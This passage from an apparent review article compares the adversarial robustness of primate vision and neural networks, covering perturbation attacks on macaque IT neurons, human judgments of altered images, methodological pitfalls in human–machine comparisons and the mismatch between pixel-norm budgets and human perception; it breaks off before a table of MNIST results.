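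To attack a human face, they first averaged the neurons' responses to monkey faces. They then changed the pixels step by step to move the predicted response to the human face toward this average. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels kept the changes smooth. They did not use the classifier's category scores.

The team published a substantially revised version in 2022, with larger image changes and more comparison methods. In it, they altered human faces toward monkey faces, monkey faces toward human faces, and cloudy random noise toward human faces. To score the neurons, the researchers trained a simple decoder to identify a picture's category from the firing rates that unaltered pictures evoked, then gave it the firing rates for the altered ones. An attack succeeded if the decoder chose the target category. Human viewers sorted the same images into two categories, seeing each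 for at least a second with no mask. The table gives success rates for the largest changes, which had a root-mean-square size of 28 grey levels.

| Direction of change | Decoder reading monkey neurons | Human viewers | Most successful method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face toward monkey face | Below 50% | 64% | The model fitted to neurons |
| Monkey face toward human face | High, but plain image damage also scored high | 77% | For people, blending with an aligned human face |
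| Noise toward human face | 91% | 94% | Blending with a human face |

The dramatic result in the last row is weak evidence of fragility, because a faint face laid over noise is a picture of a face, and people readily see faces. In the middle row, even untargeted damage such as blur changed the decoder's classification, so Yuan and colleagues set those neural results aside as uninterpretable. The informative case is the change from human to monkey faces, where the fitted model beat blending in both the neurons and the human viewers. Knowledge of 22 neurons therefore helped to find changes that an ordinary mixture of two pictures would miss.

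The researchers also made images that fooled a group of 14 standard networks, without using any neural data. These images had almost no effect on the neurons. In the noise condition, the decoder assigned 0.6% of them to the face category, compared with 0.4% of unaltered noise pictures. The images were generally ineffective on people too. This agrees with the human experiments, in which perturbations from standard networks had small effects at most.

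Images that the decoder misclassified from the monkeys' neural activity also tended to fool people. Across individual images, the correlation was at least 0.24 in every direction, about as high as it could be given how much people disagreed with one another. So the decoder's errors partly predict what a viewer will report, even a viewer of another species.

The attack was probably far from the strongest possible, because the model standing in for the neurons was rough. Its predictions correlated with the neurons' actual responses at 0.4 on average in the revised version (0.70 in the first version). Similar models fitted only to unaltered pictures predicted responses to the altered ones much less well, for all eight networks the team tried. An attacker with a better model might have needed much smaller changes.

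### What the monkeys themselves chose

The first version of the work also reported a behavioral test on monkeys, for which it is often cited. Two macaques learned to sort human and monkey faces by touching one of two buttons, with about 95% accuracy. Altered human faces then appeared on 5% of trials. One macaque chose "monkey" for 56% of the most strongly altered faces and the other for 46%. Human viewers made the same mistake on 24% of them.

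Rates close to 50% are hard to interpret in a two-button task, because guessing would also produce them. The monkeys had some reason to guess, since they were rewarded on a random half of the altered trials whatever they chose. But guessing out of indifference doesn't explain everything, because the comparison images, including blends and images that fooled an ordinary network, also earned random rewards, and the monkeys misclassified them significantly less often. The altered pictures might still have confused the animals without looking like monkeys. Individual pictures varied widely in how often they fooled the animals, but with one to eight trials per picture, chance would produce a good part of that variation.

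The revised version leaves out the behavioural results from monkeys. Its two monkeys only looked at a fixation point while the researchers recorded from their neurons, and all the choices come from people. The earlier percentages can't simply be carried over to the revised version, because the scale of the image changes also differs. The strongest changes had a mean squared error of 100 in the first version and 800 in the revised one, or 10 and 28 grey levels in root-mean-square terms. The only evidence on monkeys' own choices therefore comes from two animals in a preliminary report. It is enough to suggest that monkeys are not immune, but not to show whether they are more or less stable than people.

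In one of the omitted results, Yuan and colleagues gave one of the monkeys a form of adversarial training for a month, rewarding it for classifying altered faces by their original category. Its error rate on altered human faces that it had not trained on fell from 48% to 27% after a week and to 10% by the end, close to its 5% error rate on unaltered human faces. The monkey may have come to see the faces differently, or it may have learned what altered human faces look like and which button to press for them. In either case, if the result holds up, the monkey's stability would depend on its training, and "primate invariance" would be a less fixed target than the phrase suggests.

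### The worst case for a single neuron

Guo and colleagues set out to attack IT with perturbations of the size used in machine learning, well below those of the face experiments. They also needed a measure that would let them compare a neuron, which fires so many spikes per second, with a network unit, whose output has no natural scale. Their solution was to divide the largest change in response by the normal spread of responses. For site $i$ with response $r_i(x)$ to image $x$, the normalised adversarial sensitivity at budget $\varepsilon$ is

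$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} \left|\,r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\,\right|\,\right]$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the site's response across many unaltered photographs. Suppose a site's firing rate has a standard deviation of 40 spikes per second, and the worst perturbation within the budget changes its rate by 60 on average. The sensitivity is then 1.5, meaning that the perturbation moves the site one and a half times as far as a typical change of photograph would. (Neuroscientists speak of a "site" because one electrode often picks up several neighbouring neurons.)

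Nobody can compute the maximum in the formula for a living neuron, so Guo and colleagues estimated a lower bound on it, using a model that they improved over six days of recording from one macaque. They started with a robust ResNet-50, trained with an L2 budget of 2, and connected one of its late layers to 21 simulated sites using initially random weights.

Each day the researchers took a new batch of photographs and used projected gradient descent to find the perturbations that would most raise or lower each simulated site's response. The monkey then saw the original and perturbed photographs in shuffled order for 100 milliseconds each, over about five hours. An original and its perturbed version appeared 25 minutes apart on average, so the neurons were unlikely to be responding to the repetition. After the session, they retrained the whole model on the new recordings, including those for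 perturbations that had failed, and used it to plan the next day's attack. At a perturbation budget of 1, the effect on the real neurons grew by a factor of 2.7 between the second and sixth days.

Neurons never respond in exactly the same way twice, which could easily inflate the result. The researchers therefore counted a change in firing rate as positive when it went in the direction that the previous day's model had predicted and as negative when it went the other way, so that random fluctuations cancel. Averaging the absolute differences would have shown some "sensitivity" even between two identical pictures. When the model gets the direction wrong, the estimate comes out too low, so the method errs toward making neurons look stable.

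### IT sites against network units

The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units in a standard ResNet-50's last layer before classification. Perturbations shifted those units' responses by more than ten times their normal spread. So far, this fits the common belief that primate vision is more robust.

But two robust networks, both trained with an L2 budget of 3, had units that were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The difference in attack methods strengthens this finding, because the researchers ran 100 white-box attacks on each network unit but attacked the neurons through an imperfect model. Better attacks on the neurons could only raise the sensitivity measured in IT.

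The recordings came from only 21 sites in one animal, although every site became more responsive as the budget rose from 1 to 10. The choice of layer is a bigger weakness. The comparison used units from the network's last layer before classification, but an earlier layer matched IT best in the team's own tests. Sensitivity can change from layer to layer, so the finding that IT is slightly more sensitive than a robust network could change if IT were compared with a different layer. These doubts matter less for the gap between IT and the standard network, which is tenfold.

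The perturbations could also override the sites' category preferences. For each site, the researchers found which of the 1,000 ImageNet categories evoked the strongest response and which the weakest, then perturbed photographs from the weakest category to increase the site's response. One site responded weakly to dogs, but an L2 budget of 2.5 was enough to raise its response to a dog to the level of its preferred category. The average budget needed across 17 sites was 4.0. At a budget of 10, the perturbed photographs evoked an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the sites' preferred categories.

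The perturbed photographs usually did not look like the site's preferred category, even at a budget of 10. A photograph of a dog can make a site fire as it would for its preferred category and still look like a dog. At the smallest budget, people could not see the changes. Guo and colleagues showed 50 people two pictures in quick succession and asked whether they were identical. With a budget of 1, a smaller change than turning one pixel from black to white, people answered correctly 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored 97% when the two pictures were obviously different, so they were paying attention.

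Random noise and blending with another photograph changed the neural sites' responses much less than the fitted attack did under the same limit on the size of the image change. This helps explain why neuroscientists, who had not optimised their image changes in this way, had not noticed the sensitivity earlier.

### Steering some sites and sparing others

A perturbation might change the response at one site by altering the picture in some general way that changes the responses at all the others too. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, DiCarlo and three colleagues tested how selective the effect can be in three macaques. On one day they recorded how a small group of IT sites, usually about ten, responded to at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to those sites and used it to design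 perturbations that would change the group's responses in a chosen way, such as raising site 3 and leaving the rest alone. They showed the monkey the perturbed images the next day.

In three cases, the perturbed photographs targeted a single site, and they raised the activity of those sites by an average of 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations. The first site fired between 54 and 294 times per second for ordinary photographs and averaged 514 for the perturbed ones. The other sites in the group mostly stayed near their usual responses. The team then chose 40 directions, most of which combined several sites. The average shift in the intended direction was 2.7 standard deviations, or about two thirds of a site's usual range from minimum to maximum. If five sites share such a shift equally, each moves by about 1.2 standard deviations.

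On single photographs, the intended shift was 2.6 times as large as the side effects. Averaging over photographs raised the ratio to 4.9, because the side effects pointed in different directions across photographs and partly cancelled. If a brain area pooled IT signals over a second or two, the ratio in the pooled signal would be closer to 4.9.

The model predicted larger shifts and smaller side effects than the monkeys' neurons showed, though it ranked the directions from easy to hard fairly well. Some of the shortfall comes from the fitting. In a simulation where a copy of the same network replaced the monkey, the ratio of intended effect to side effects reached only a fifth of its predicted value, even with as many training images as ImageNet contains. The remaining error could come from differences between individual animals or from ways in which all current networks differ from IT.

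They also tested whether the effect depended on flashing unrelated pictures with blank gaps between them. They cropped photographs of everyday scenes into sequences of eight views, each lasting about as long as an ordinary glance, and perturbed every view. The shift was 2.9 standard deviations, close to the 3.2 in the matched laboratory condition. But each view needed its own perturbation. In the model, a single fixed pattern added to every photograph had no net effect, so a viewer would need to wear something like augmented-reality glasses that recompute the perturbation at every glance.

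The researchers judged the changes nearly invisible by looking at the pictures. They did not measure whether people or monkeys could detect the changes or gave different answers because of them. The optimisation penalised side effects on other neurons but did not limit how much the pixels could change. The researchers suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept, which would explain how neurons' responses can change so much while the picture looks the same.

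### Why robust networks steer neurons better

The six-day attack and the steering experiments both started from robust networks. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether that choice matters. They recorded from the face patches of two macaques and fitted two models to each site, one built on a standard ResNet-50 and one on a robust version. For many sites, the two models predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well.

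The researchers then used each model to make series of images designed to raise or lower a site's response in 11 even steps, starting from each of ten photographs. In the first monkey, firing rates tracked the intended steps with an average correlation of 0.86 for the robust model and 0.47 for the standard one. In the second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31. The team also made images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other suppression. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses. The robust model's images tended to emphasise the contours of faces, while the standard model's relied more on textures such as hair and fur.

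Each of those comparisons rests on five sites, but related experiments had similar results. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes tests of ten networks on five macaques. The robust versions of ResNet and of a vision transformer steered neurons most consistently. The recordings also covered two earlier visual areas, V3 and V4. A longer study by Prince and colleagues followed in 2026, and Reznik and colleagues cite it as evidence that robust networks give stronger control over neurons than standard ones.

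Two models can predict a neuron equally well but differ greatly in how well they steer it. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to differences between the models that natural photographs do not test. For example, suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature, such as the outline of a face, which varies across photographs with a standard deviation of 1. A fine texture varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 and has no effect on the neuron. A model fitted to noisy recordings gives the outline its correct weight of 1 but wrongly gives the texture a weight of 3.

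Despite this error, the model's predictions correlate at 0.96 with the neuron's response on ordinary photographs, because the texture varies so little in them. But an attack on the model follows its weights, so it mostly changes the texture. This gives only weak control of the neuron, and the model overestimates the attack's effect tenfold. For each unit of image change, the model predicts a rise of 3.2 in the neuron's response, but the actual rise is 0.32.

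Consistent with this account, Wang and colleagues report that models that fail to control neurons tend to make fine-grained changes to images. Some of these models can still predict which images made by other models will work, which is expected if their errors lie mainly in features that are unchanged in the better images. Adversarial training reduces a network's reliance on such weak features, so it would remove many of these misleading directions before anyone fits the network to a neuron.

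The steering experiments suggest that older attacks, designed on standard networks, barely moved monkey neurons because they largely changed images in directions to which the neurons are insensitive. The small effect of those attacks may therefore not mean that the neurons are robust. However, good control over a neuron is only a local result and does not show that a network shares a primate's category boundaries.

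### From a neuron to a decision

This evidence does not yet show that a macaque viewing a perturbed image sees the wrong object. Suppose a category decision depends on the average response of 100 IT sites. A perturbation that moves only one site by 3 standard deviations moves the average by 0.03 standard deviations, which will rarely change the decision. To change it reliably, an attacker has to move many sites in the same direction at once.

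How hard it is to shift all 100 sites at once depends on whether they respond to the same pixel changes. If each site responds to its own unrelated pattern, the attacker has to divide the budget among 100 patterns. Under an L2 budget, this shrinks the effect on each site by the square root of 100, from 3 standard deviations to 0.3. If all the sites respond to one shared pattern, the attacker can use the whole budget on that pattern, and the population is as fragile as a single site.

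IT cortex seems to lie between these extremes. Gaziv et al. could raise activity at one site with little effect on its neighbours, so the patterns must be partly separate. They must also overlap, because the researchers found no effective perturbations with the fitted model when they allowed no side effects. The experiments used about ten sites at a time, in an area with some 10 million neurons, so they can't show how much protection the full population gives.

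Comparisons with behaviour suggest that later stages of processing absorb some of the disturbance to IT neurons. An L2 budget of 2.5 to 4 could overturn the preference of a single IT site, while steering even a tenth of people's answers to a chosen category took a budget of about 9. Part of that gap could come from the difference in species, or from the fact that the attack on neurons improved over six days of feedback while the attack on people had none.

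They don't absorb all of it. Researchers can stimulate a small part of IT without changing the image by making its neurons sensitive to light. In *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?* (2026), monkeys learned to report such stimulation. They detected it better with some images on the screen than with others, and worst when the screen was blank. The experimenters consider two explanations for the blank-screen result. Activity within IT may damp the disturbance, or the extra spikes may reach later areas but fall short of the threshold those areas need. Either way, the effect of a change in IT activity depends on what else the animal is seeing. The task measures only whether the monkey notices a disturbance, not whether the disturbance would make it mistake a dog for a cat.

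The sensitivity of single units is also an unreliable guide to the stability of a whole system. Units in robust networks are slightly less sensitive than IT sites, yet these networks still misclassify many images under attack. Two systems with similar units can therefore differ in how often they give the wrong answer, depending on how they combine those units. This weakens the case for copying IT. A network that reproduced IT's responses site by site would have units at least as sensitive as those adversarial training already produces, and it would lack whatever later areas do to keep the category stable. Training on IT recordings might still help for other reasons, which experiments could test.

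Guo and colleagues left open another explanation, that primate recognition is not very robust and no attack has been strong enough to show this. They proposed running their six-day procedure on behaviour, refitting a model to the subject's choices after each session. The most informative version would record neurons and choices in the same animal, to show which disturbances in IT affect its decisions. The 2020 experiment with monkeys came closest, but its images were designed from one monkey's neurons and tested on the choices of two others.

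## Where does the comparison between people and networks break down?

In most of these experiments, people look far more stable than ordinary networks. The widest gap comes from *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), the revised report on their experiments with altered faces. Half of people's answers changed from "human" to "monkey" when the mean squared error of the image change reached 750, compared with 2.1 for a group of standard networks. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that nobody has found a true adversarial example for human vision, only pictures that are hard, ambiguous or illusory. On this view, people and networks must process images in substantially different ways.

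But the people and the networks took different tests. Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system knows (its competence) from what it shows in a particular test (its performance). Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), illustrates this with babies. They know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support, as if surprised, but they still drop their toys because they control their hands poorly. For comparisons between people and machines, Firestone suggests giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each.

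### Attackers can search a network but not a person

Researchers test networks with white-box attacks but test people only with transfer attacks, so the measurements so far give a lower bound on human weakness and make people look more stable than they are. Yuan and colleagues concede that the gap they measured between people and networks is probably too large for this reason.

An experiment on cropped photographs shows how strong such a bias can be. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, revisited a study that had cropped photographs until most people could no longer name the object. At that point, one further small cut lowered the share of people who named the object by 0.71 on average, while networks that saw the same crops lost only 0.14. The original researchers concluded that human vision uses features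 that the networks lacked. However, they had chosen the crops at the point where people fail. When Funke and colleagues used a similar procedure to find the point where one network fails, its score fell by 0.99. Each system looked fragile on images chosen to make it fail, and most adversarial images have been designed to make networks fail.

The face experiments allow a rough correction for the attacker's inside knowledge of the networks. The changes that best made people see human faces as monkey faces came from a model fitted to monkey neurons. People reached the halfway point at a root-mean-square change of 27 grey levels. The networks misclassified 80% to 100% of the same kind of image at 14 grey levels, the smallest change in the main experiment, so they still failed at about half the change people needed, or less. However, one of the networks also supplied the features for the neural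 model, so the attacker still had some inside knowledge.

The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte has suggested that individual observers may have weaknesses of their own that nobody can yet search for. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from a standard network are less effective on a second network with the same design and training but a different random start. If two networks this similar have partly different weak points, two people might too.

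Finding a weakness specific to one person's vision by asking that person to judge images would take a very long time. If an experimenter changed the 150,528 values of an ImageNet-sized picture one at a time and the viewer needed two seconds to judge each change, estimating a single gradient would take 84 hours. An attack of 200 steps would take almost two years of continuous viewing. More efficient searches need fewer judgments, but people's answers are noisy, and a change to one pixel value is far too faint to judge.

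Defining the correct label as people's shared answer weakens the claim that people have no true adversarial examples, because under that definition no image could be adversarial for people in general. An image could still be adversarial for one viewer if it misled that person while everyone else still gave the original label. Nobody has reported a thorough search for such images, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that they don't exist.

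### Measuring the gap in the same units

The two mean squared errors, 750 and 2.1, differ about 360-fold. Pixel budgets are not squared, so we take square roots to compare errors with them. This gives 27.4 and 1.4 grey levels, which differ about 19-fold. The table converts the main thresholds to this scale, with L-infinity budgets shown as upper limits.

| System | What happened at this size | Root-mean-square change, in grey levels | Study |
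|---|---|---|---|
| People | Half of altered human faces called "monkey" | 27.4 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Standard networks | Same | 1.4 | Yuan and colleagues |
| People | Half of altered monkey faces called "human" | 23.5 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Standard networks | Same | 2.1 | Yuan and colleagues |
| People | Half of altered noise pictures called "face" | 8.4 (extrapolated) | Yuan and colleagues |
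| Standard networks | Same | 72.9 | Yuan and colleagues |
| People | 10% chose the target among nine animals | 5.9 | Gaziv and colleagues |
| People | 60% chose the target among nine animals | 19.7 | Gaziv and colleagues |
| People, brief view | Errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points | At most 32 | Elsayed and colleagues |
| People, side-by-side view | 52% made the predicted choice, against 50% by chance | At most 2 | Veerabadran and colleagues |
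| Single macaque IT sites | Response to the least preferred category rose to that for the preferred one | 2.6 | Guo and colleagues |

The rows do not form a ranking, because a 52% share in a forced choice is much easier to reach than a 60% share among nine answers. L2 figures would mislead further, because Yuan and colleagues used greyscale pictures, which have a third as many values as colour ones. Their threshold of 27.4 grey levels is an L2 change of 24, which is smaller than Gaziv and colleagues' budget of 30 in total but larger per pixel value.

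For noise pictures the order reverses, and people look almost nine times as fragile as networks. But people had an easier test, because they only had to choose between "face" and "non-face", while a network had to score "face" above 1,000 other categories. Being asked about faces may also have led people to look for them.

The attack on the networks was also poor. The gradient attack needed a change of 73 grey levels, but replacing the noise with the most similar face photograph would have required a change of only about 43 and worked every time. A measured threshold therefore depends on the quality of the attack as well as on the system, even when the attacker has full access.

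### When people must pick a label

A forced choice can make people seem to share a network's mistake when they have only noticed a faint resemblance. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018; journal version 2019), Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments with 1,800 people recruited online. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", patterns that look like no particular object but a network confidently labels as, for example, a bagel. In most of the experiments, people had to guess which label a machine had given.

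In the first experiment, people chose between the network's label and a random one, and picked the network's label 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone stressed instead that 98% of people agreed with the network more often than chance. They reported similar figures throughout, including when people chose from 48 labels and were asked only "What is this?". They concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines misclassify images.

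That second figure counts people, not answers. Someone guessing among 48 labels for 48 images would match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing under this rule. Among the 335 real participants in the two 48-label experiments, none matched the network on as many as half the images. The table sets Zhou and Firestone's count of people beside the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated.

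| Task | People counted as agreeing | Answers that matched the network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Eight images resembling television static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 87% | 73% | 50% |
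| Objects with an altered surface texture | 83% | 60% | 50% |

A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, used a stricter count that included people only if their own score was unlikely to be due to chance. The share in the second row fell from 91% to 31%, and the share for digits from 89% to 15%. Participants mostly answered "8", whatever digit the network reported. This count is too strict when each person gave few answers, as with the eight static images, so average agreement is the better measure.

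Average agreement between people and the network is above chance, but a few images account for much of it. On 21 of the 48 fooling images in the 48-label task, people chose the network's label no more often than chance. Some of the most successful images looked like the object they were labelled as, such as the "chainlink fence" image, which clearly shows a chainlink fence.

Dujmović and colleagues then varied the tests in five new experiments. One used a picture of a bright orange curve that the network called a volcano. Some participants chose between "volcano" and three other labels that also suit such a curve: lighter, missile and table lamp. Across ten pictures, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time when the other labels were chosen to compete in this way, and 49.8% of the time when they were random. Guessing would give 25%. Agreement could also fall from well above chance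 to below it when the pictures were replaced with others made by the same method for the same categories. For static-like images that the team made with a standard attack, agreement was at chance.

The experimenters picked the competing labels by eye to make the choice hard, so neither 28.5% nor 74% is a neutral measure. The difference between them still shows how much the available labels affect the result. Another of the experiments used pictures that fooled at least nine of ten networks. Two randomly chosen networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time, so people mostly did not make the mistakes that the networks shared.

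Zhou and Firestone also see a limit in the networks' task. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one. A network has to pick the best label on its list, so it cannot express that difference. Giving people the same list is therefore a fair way to test which features both systems can detect, but a poor way to learn what people think they are looking at.

A simple model shows how a perturbation can influence which of two pictures people call more cat-like, yet almost never change what they name a picture. Suppose a viewer's impression of how cat-like a picture is varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and a perturbation raises it by 0.18. The viewer will call the perturbed picture more cat-like than an unperturbed one beside it 55% of the time, about the rate in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments. Now suppose the viewer has to name a picture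 of an omelette, and the impression "omelette" is normally 4 units stronger than "cat". The same perturbation raises the chance of answering "cat" from about 0.2% to 0.3%.

Gaziv and colleagues gave people nine buttons, which avoids part of this problem because people who still saw the original animal could say so. But there was no button for an unrecognisable picture. Someone who recognised nothing and guessed at random would miss the original category eight times in nine (89%). They report nearly the same rate, 90%, for their untargeted perturbations, so we cannot tell from that figure alone whether people saw another animal or only a mess. The targeted result is stronger evidence, since people chose the target far more often than they would have by guessing.

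### Short exposures, eyes and screens

Experiments that show pictures briefly and then mask them make people's perception look less stable than it is in everyday life. The usual explanation is that signals first travel from the eye to the areas that recognise objects, which then send signals back that can correct the first impression. A mask fills the early visual areas with new input before this feedback has finished. Yuan and colleagues put accuracy on unaltered pictures under such conditions at around 65%, close enough to the 50% expected from guessing that a weak hint can easily sway people's answers.

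For some questions, showing people an image only briefly is still the fairer test. Most image classifiers pass information forward once, and Firestone recommends brief viewing as one way to place machine-like limits on people. No viewing time exactly matches a single forward pass, though. Funke and colleagues point out that a network that keeps no record of earlier moments has no equivalent of viewing time.

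It is also too early to credit feedback for people's extra stability. Funke and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50, which has no feedback, to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and it learned the task well from 28,000 examples. Earlier networks without feedback had failed to learn this task, which researchers took as evidence that it needs feedback, and Firestone had used the failure as an example of a difference that survives fair testing. Longer viewing also did little to protect people from the perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues made with a robust network.

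The limits of the eye and the screen, by contrast, make people look more stable. A network receives every pixel value at full precision, but some perturbations are too small for an ordinary 8-bit display to reproduce. Firestone notes that people then have nothing to respond to.

Larger perturbations can still be too fine or too faint for the eye to detect. Gaziv and colleagues' pictures covered about 6 degrees of the visual field, at roughly 37 pixels per degree, so the finest pattern they could hold has about 18 pairs of light and dark stripes per degree. People can see detail that fine at the centre of gaze if the contrast is high, but they are much more sensitive to coarser patterns. A change of two grey levels around mid-grey has a contrast of only a few percent on a typical screen. Viewers might notice it as a broad shadow but miss it as pixel-sized grain, especially away from the centre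 of gaze. Participants recruited online also use their own screens, which adds uncontrolled differences in how the pictures are displayed.

If a perturbation never gets past the eye, people's failure to notice it cannot show that the brain handles categories differently from a network. This was one reason Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of their networks. For labelling, however, it hardly matters why people miss a perturbation, because they report the same category either way.

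Dujmović and colleagues doubt that poor eyesight explains most of the difference between people and networks. Networks also fail when an attacker recolours an object or turns it to an unusual angle, and people see these changes clearly. This is a good argument that eyesight is not the complete explanation, but it doesn't show how much eyesight contributes to people's stability against the faint perturbations used in adversarial training.

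### A crowd compared with one network

Studies usually combine results from many human viewers but often test only a single trained network. If 90% of the human answers name the right object, every picture might have fooled one viewer in ten, or a tenth of the pictures might have fooled everyone. Only the second case shows a weakness that all viewers share.

Majority votes can further exaggerate people's robustness. Suppose each of 11 viewers misclassifies 30% of perturbed images. The majority is wrong on only about 8% of images if their errors are independent, but on 30% if they all fail on the same images. A fair comparison would be between one person and one network, or between a group of people and a group of networks. Yuan and colleagues came closer to comparing groups, since they averaged the outputs of 14 networks and collected answers from four or five people per image. But they had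 also designed the attack on those 14 networks, so the networks didn't have the advantage of facing an attack designed on others.

Researchers also filter and correct the human data. Yuan and colleagues kept only participants who classified more than 95% of unaltered pictures correctly, and Gaziv and colleagues screened their participants and corrected for lapses of attention. Both steps make sense if the aim is to measure competence, because a bored participant can press the wrong button without misperceiving the picture. But the resulting scores describe only attentive people performing well.

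*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Buckner, 2019) warns that researchers examine a machine's score much more critically than the human score they compare it with, and so judge machines against an inflated idea of human ability. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) likewise argues that accurate claims about algorithms depend on rigorously measuring how people perform on the same task.

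### Which comparisons hold up?

The most reliable comparisons keep the viewers, the task and the size of the change fixed, and vary only the source of the perturbation, as Gaziv and colleagues do when they contrast standard and robust networks. Weak eyesight, poor screens and missing response buttons affect both sets of pictures, so they cannot easily explain why only the robust network's perturbations changed people's answers. The flipped and mirrored controls in the other experiments work similarly. Together, these results firmly support the claim that people are sensitive to some small, well-chosen changes but not to random noise of the same size.

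The evidence also still supports the claim that standard networks are more fragile than people, but it doesn't reliably show how much more. Veerabadran and colleagues' perturbations swayed people far less reliably than they swayed a network that wasn't used to make them. Because that network also faced a transfer attack, the attacker's unequal access to networks and people can't explain the whole gap. The 19-fold ratio from the face experiments doesn't reliably measure human robustness, because it compares a direct attack on networks with an indirect one on people.

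For robust networks the gap is smaller and less certain. People withstood perturbations about twice as large as those that misled a network nearly identical to the one used to generate the attack. Here too, the screen and the eye could have hidden fine detail from people but not from the network, so people's real advantage could be less than twofold. On the other hand, people had no "unrecognisable" button, so some of their apparent errors may have been guesses, which would make their real advantage larger.

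People and networks could get equal scores on a task and still solve it in different ways. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it reached 99.95% accuracy, compared with 88% for people. Its accuracy fell to nearly chance when they changed the width or colour of the lines, while people did just as well with white lines as with black ones. A robust network that matched people on one type of attack could differ from them on another, so a matching robustness score is weak support for copying the mechanism of human vision.

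The use of human labels depends least on whether people or networks are more robust. To decide whether a perturbed image of a dog still shows a dog, researchers need people's judgments of that image, and it doesn't matter whether those people have undiscovered weaknesses on other images. But researchers need to give people unlimited time to look, include the original category among the answers, and let people say they can't tell.

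## Does a fixed pixel budget match what people see as the same object?

Adversarial training uses a norm in place of people's judgement, which causes two problems in practice. The budget can include images that people would relabel, so the model learns the wrong answer for them. It can also leave out many changes that people ignore, and the training does little to help the model ignore those changes too.

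### Same size, different effect

A change can far exceed the usual pixel budget and still leave people seeing the same object. Suppose a 224 by 224 pixel picture is black on one side and white on the other. Shifting it sideways by one pixel turns one column from black to white, which a viewer would hardly notice. The L-infinity size of this change is 255 grey levels, the maximum, and its L2 size is 26, almost nine times the common training budget of 3. Brightening a photograph evenly by 20 grey levels has an L2 size of 30, the same as the budget at which Gaziv and colleagues could make people report a different animal, but nobody would rename the object. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) also gives slight shifts and rotations as examples of large-norm changes that people barely see.

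Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, changed a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an L-infinity size of 240 grey levels. The rose hip was still recognisable after noise, motion blur and stronger colours, but the fourth change produced an image of another class. They then applied 30 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and JPEG compression, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs at five strengths. Many of these corruptions were as large by the same measure as swapping the photograph for one of a different class. An L-infinity budget that excludes such swaps therefore also excludes many harmless changes.

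A change with a small norm can also turn one object into another. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using an L2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A model whose prediction stayed the same under every change of that size would have to label the pineapple a goldfinch. They also cite a pattern that changes each pixel by at most 16 grey levels and makes a cat look like a printed shower curtain, another ImageNet category.

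Swapping a small object uses little of the pixel budget because few pixels change. But the usual L2 training budget of 3 allows a change of 77 grey levels in only about 33 pixels, a patch roughly 6 pixels on a side, so an attacker has little room to swap objects in a full-sized photograph. The danger is greater with small images and large budgets.

### Handwritten digits that only people relabel

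MNIST is a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, in which most pixels are close to pure black or white. A simple defence rounds every pixel to black or white, whichever is closer, before passing the image to a network. This removes most small perturbations. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) points out that it can also remove meaningful strokes. If someone adds dark grey strokes to a 1 until people read it as a 4, the defence erases the strokes and the network still classifies the image as a 1.

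In 2020, the same five researchers tested real models on such images (Tramèr et al.). To alter an 8, for example, they slightly rotated and shifted the training images of all other digits, which does not change how people read them. They chose the resulting image closest to the 8, perhaps a 3, and made the 8 more like it. In one set of images, they copied over only some clusters of differing pixels, changing about 25 of the 784 pixels. In two other sets, they could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 of the brightness range in one set and 0.4 in the other. The search did not involve any model, so they could test all the models on the same images.

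Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. For 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, everyone gave the same answer. The table shows how often at least 70% of people agreed on a new label for an altered digit, and how often three models gave that new label on the images people had relabelled. The models are a standard model, one adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and Binary-ABS, which includes the black-and-white step.

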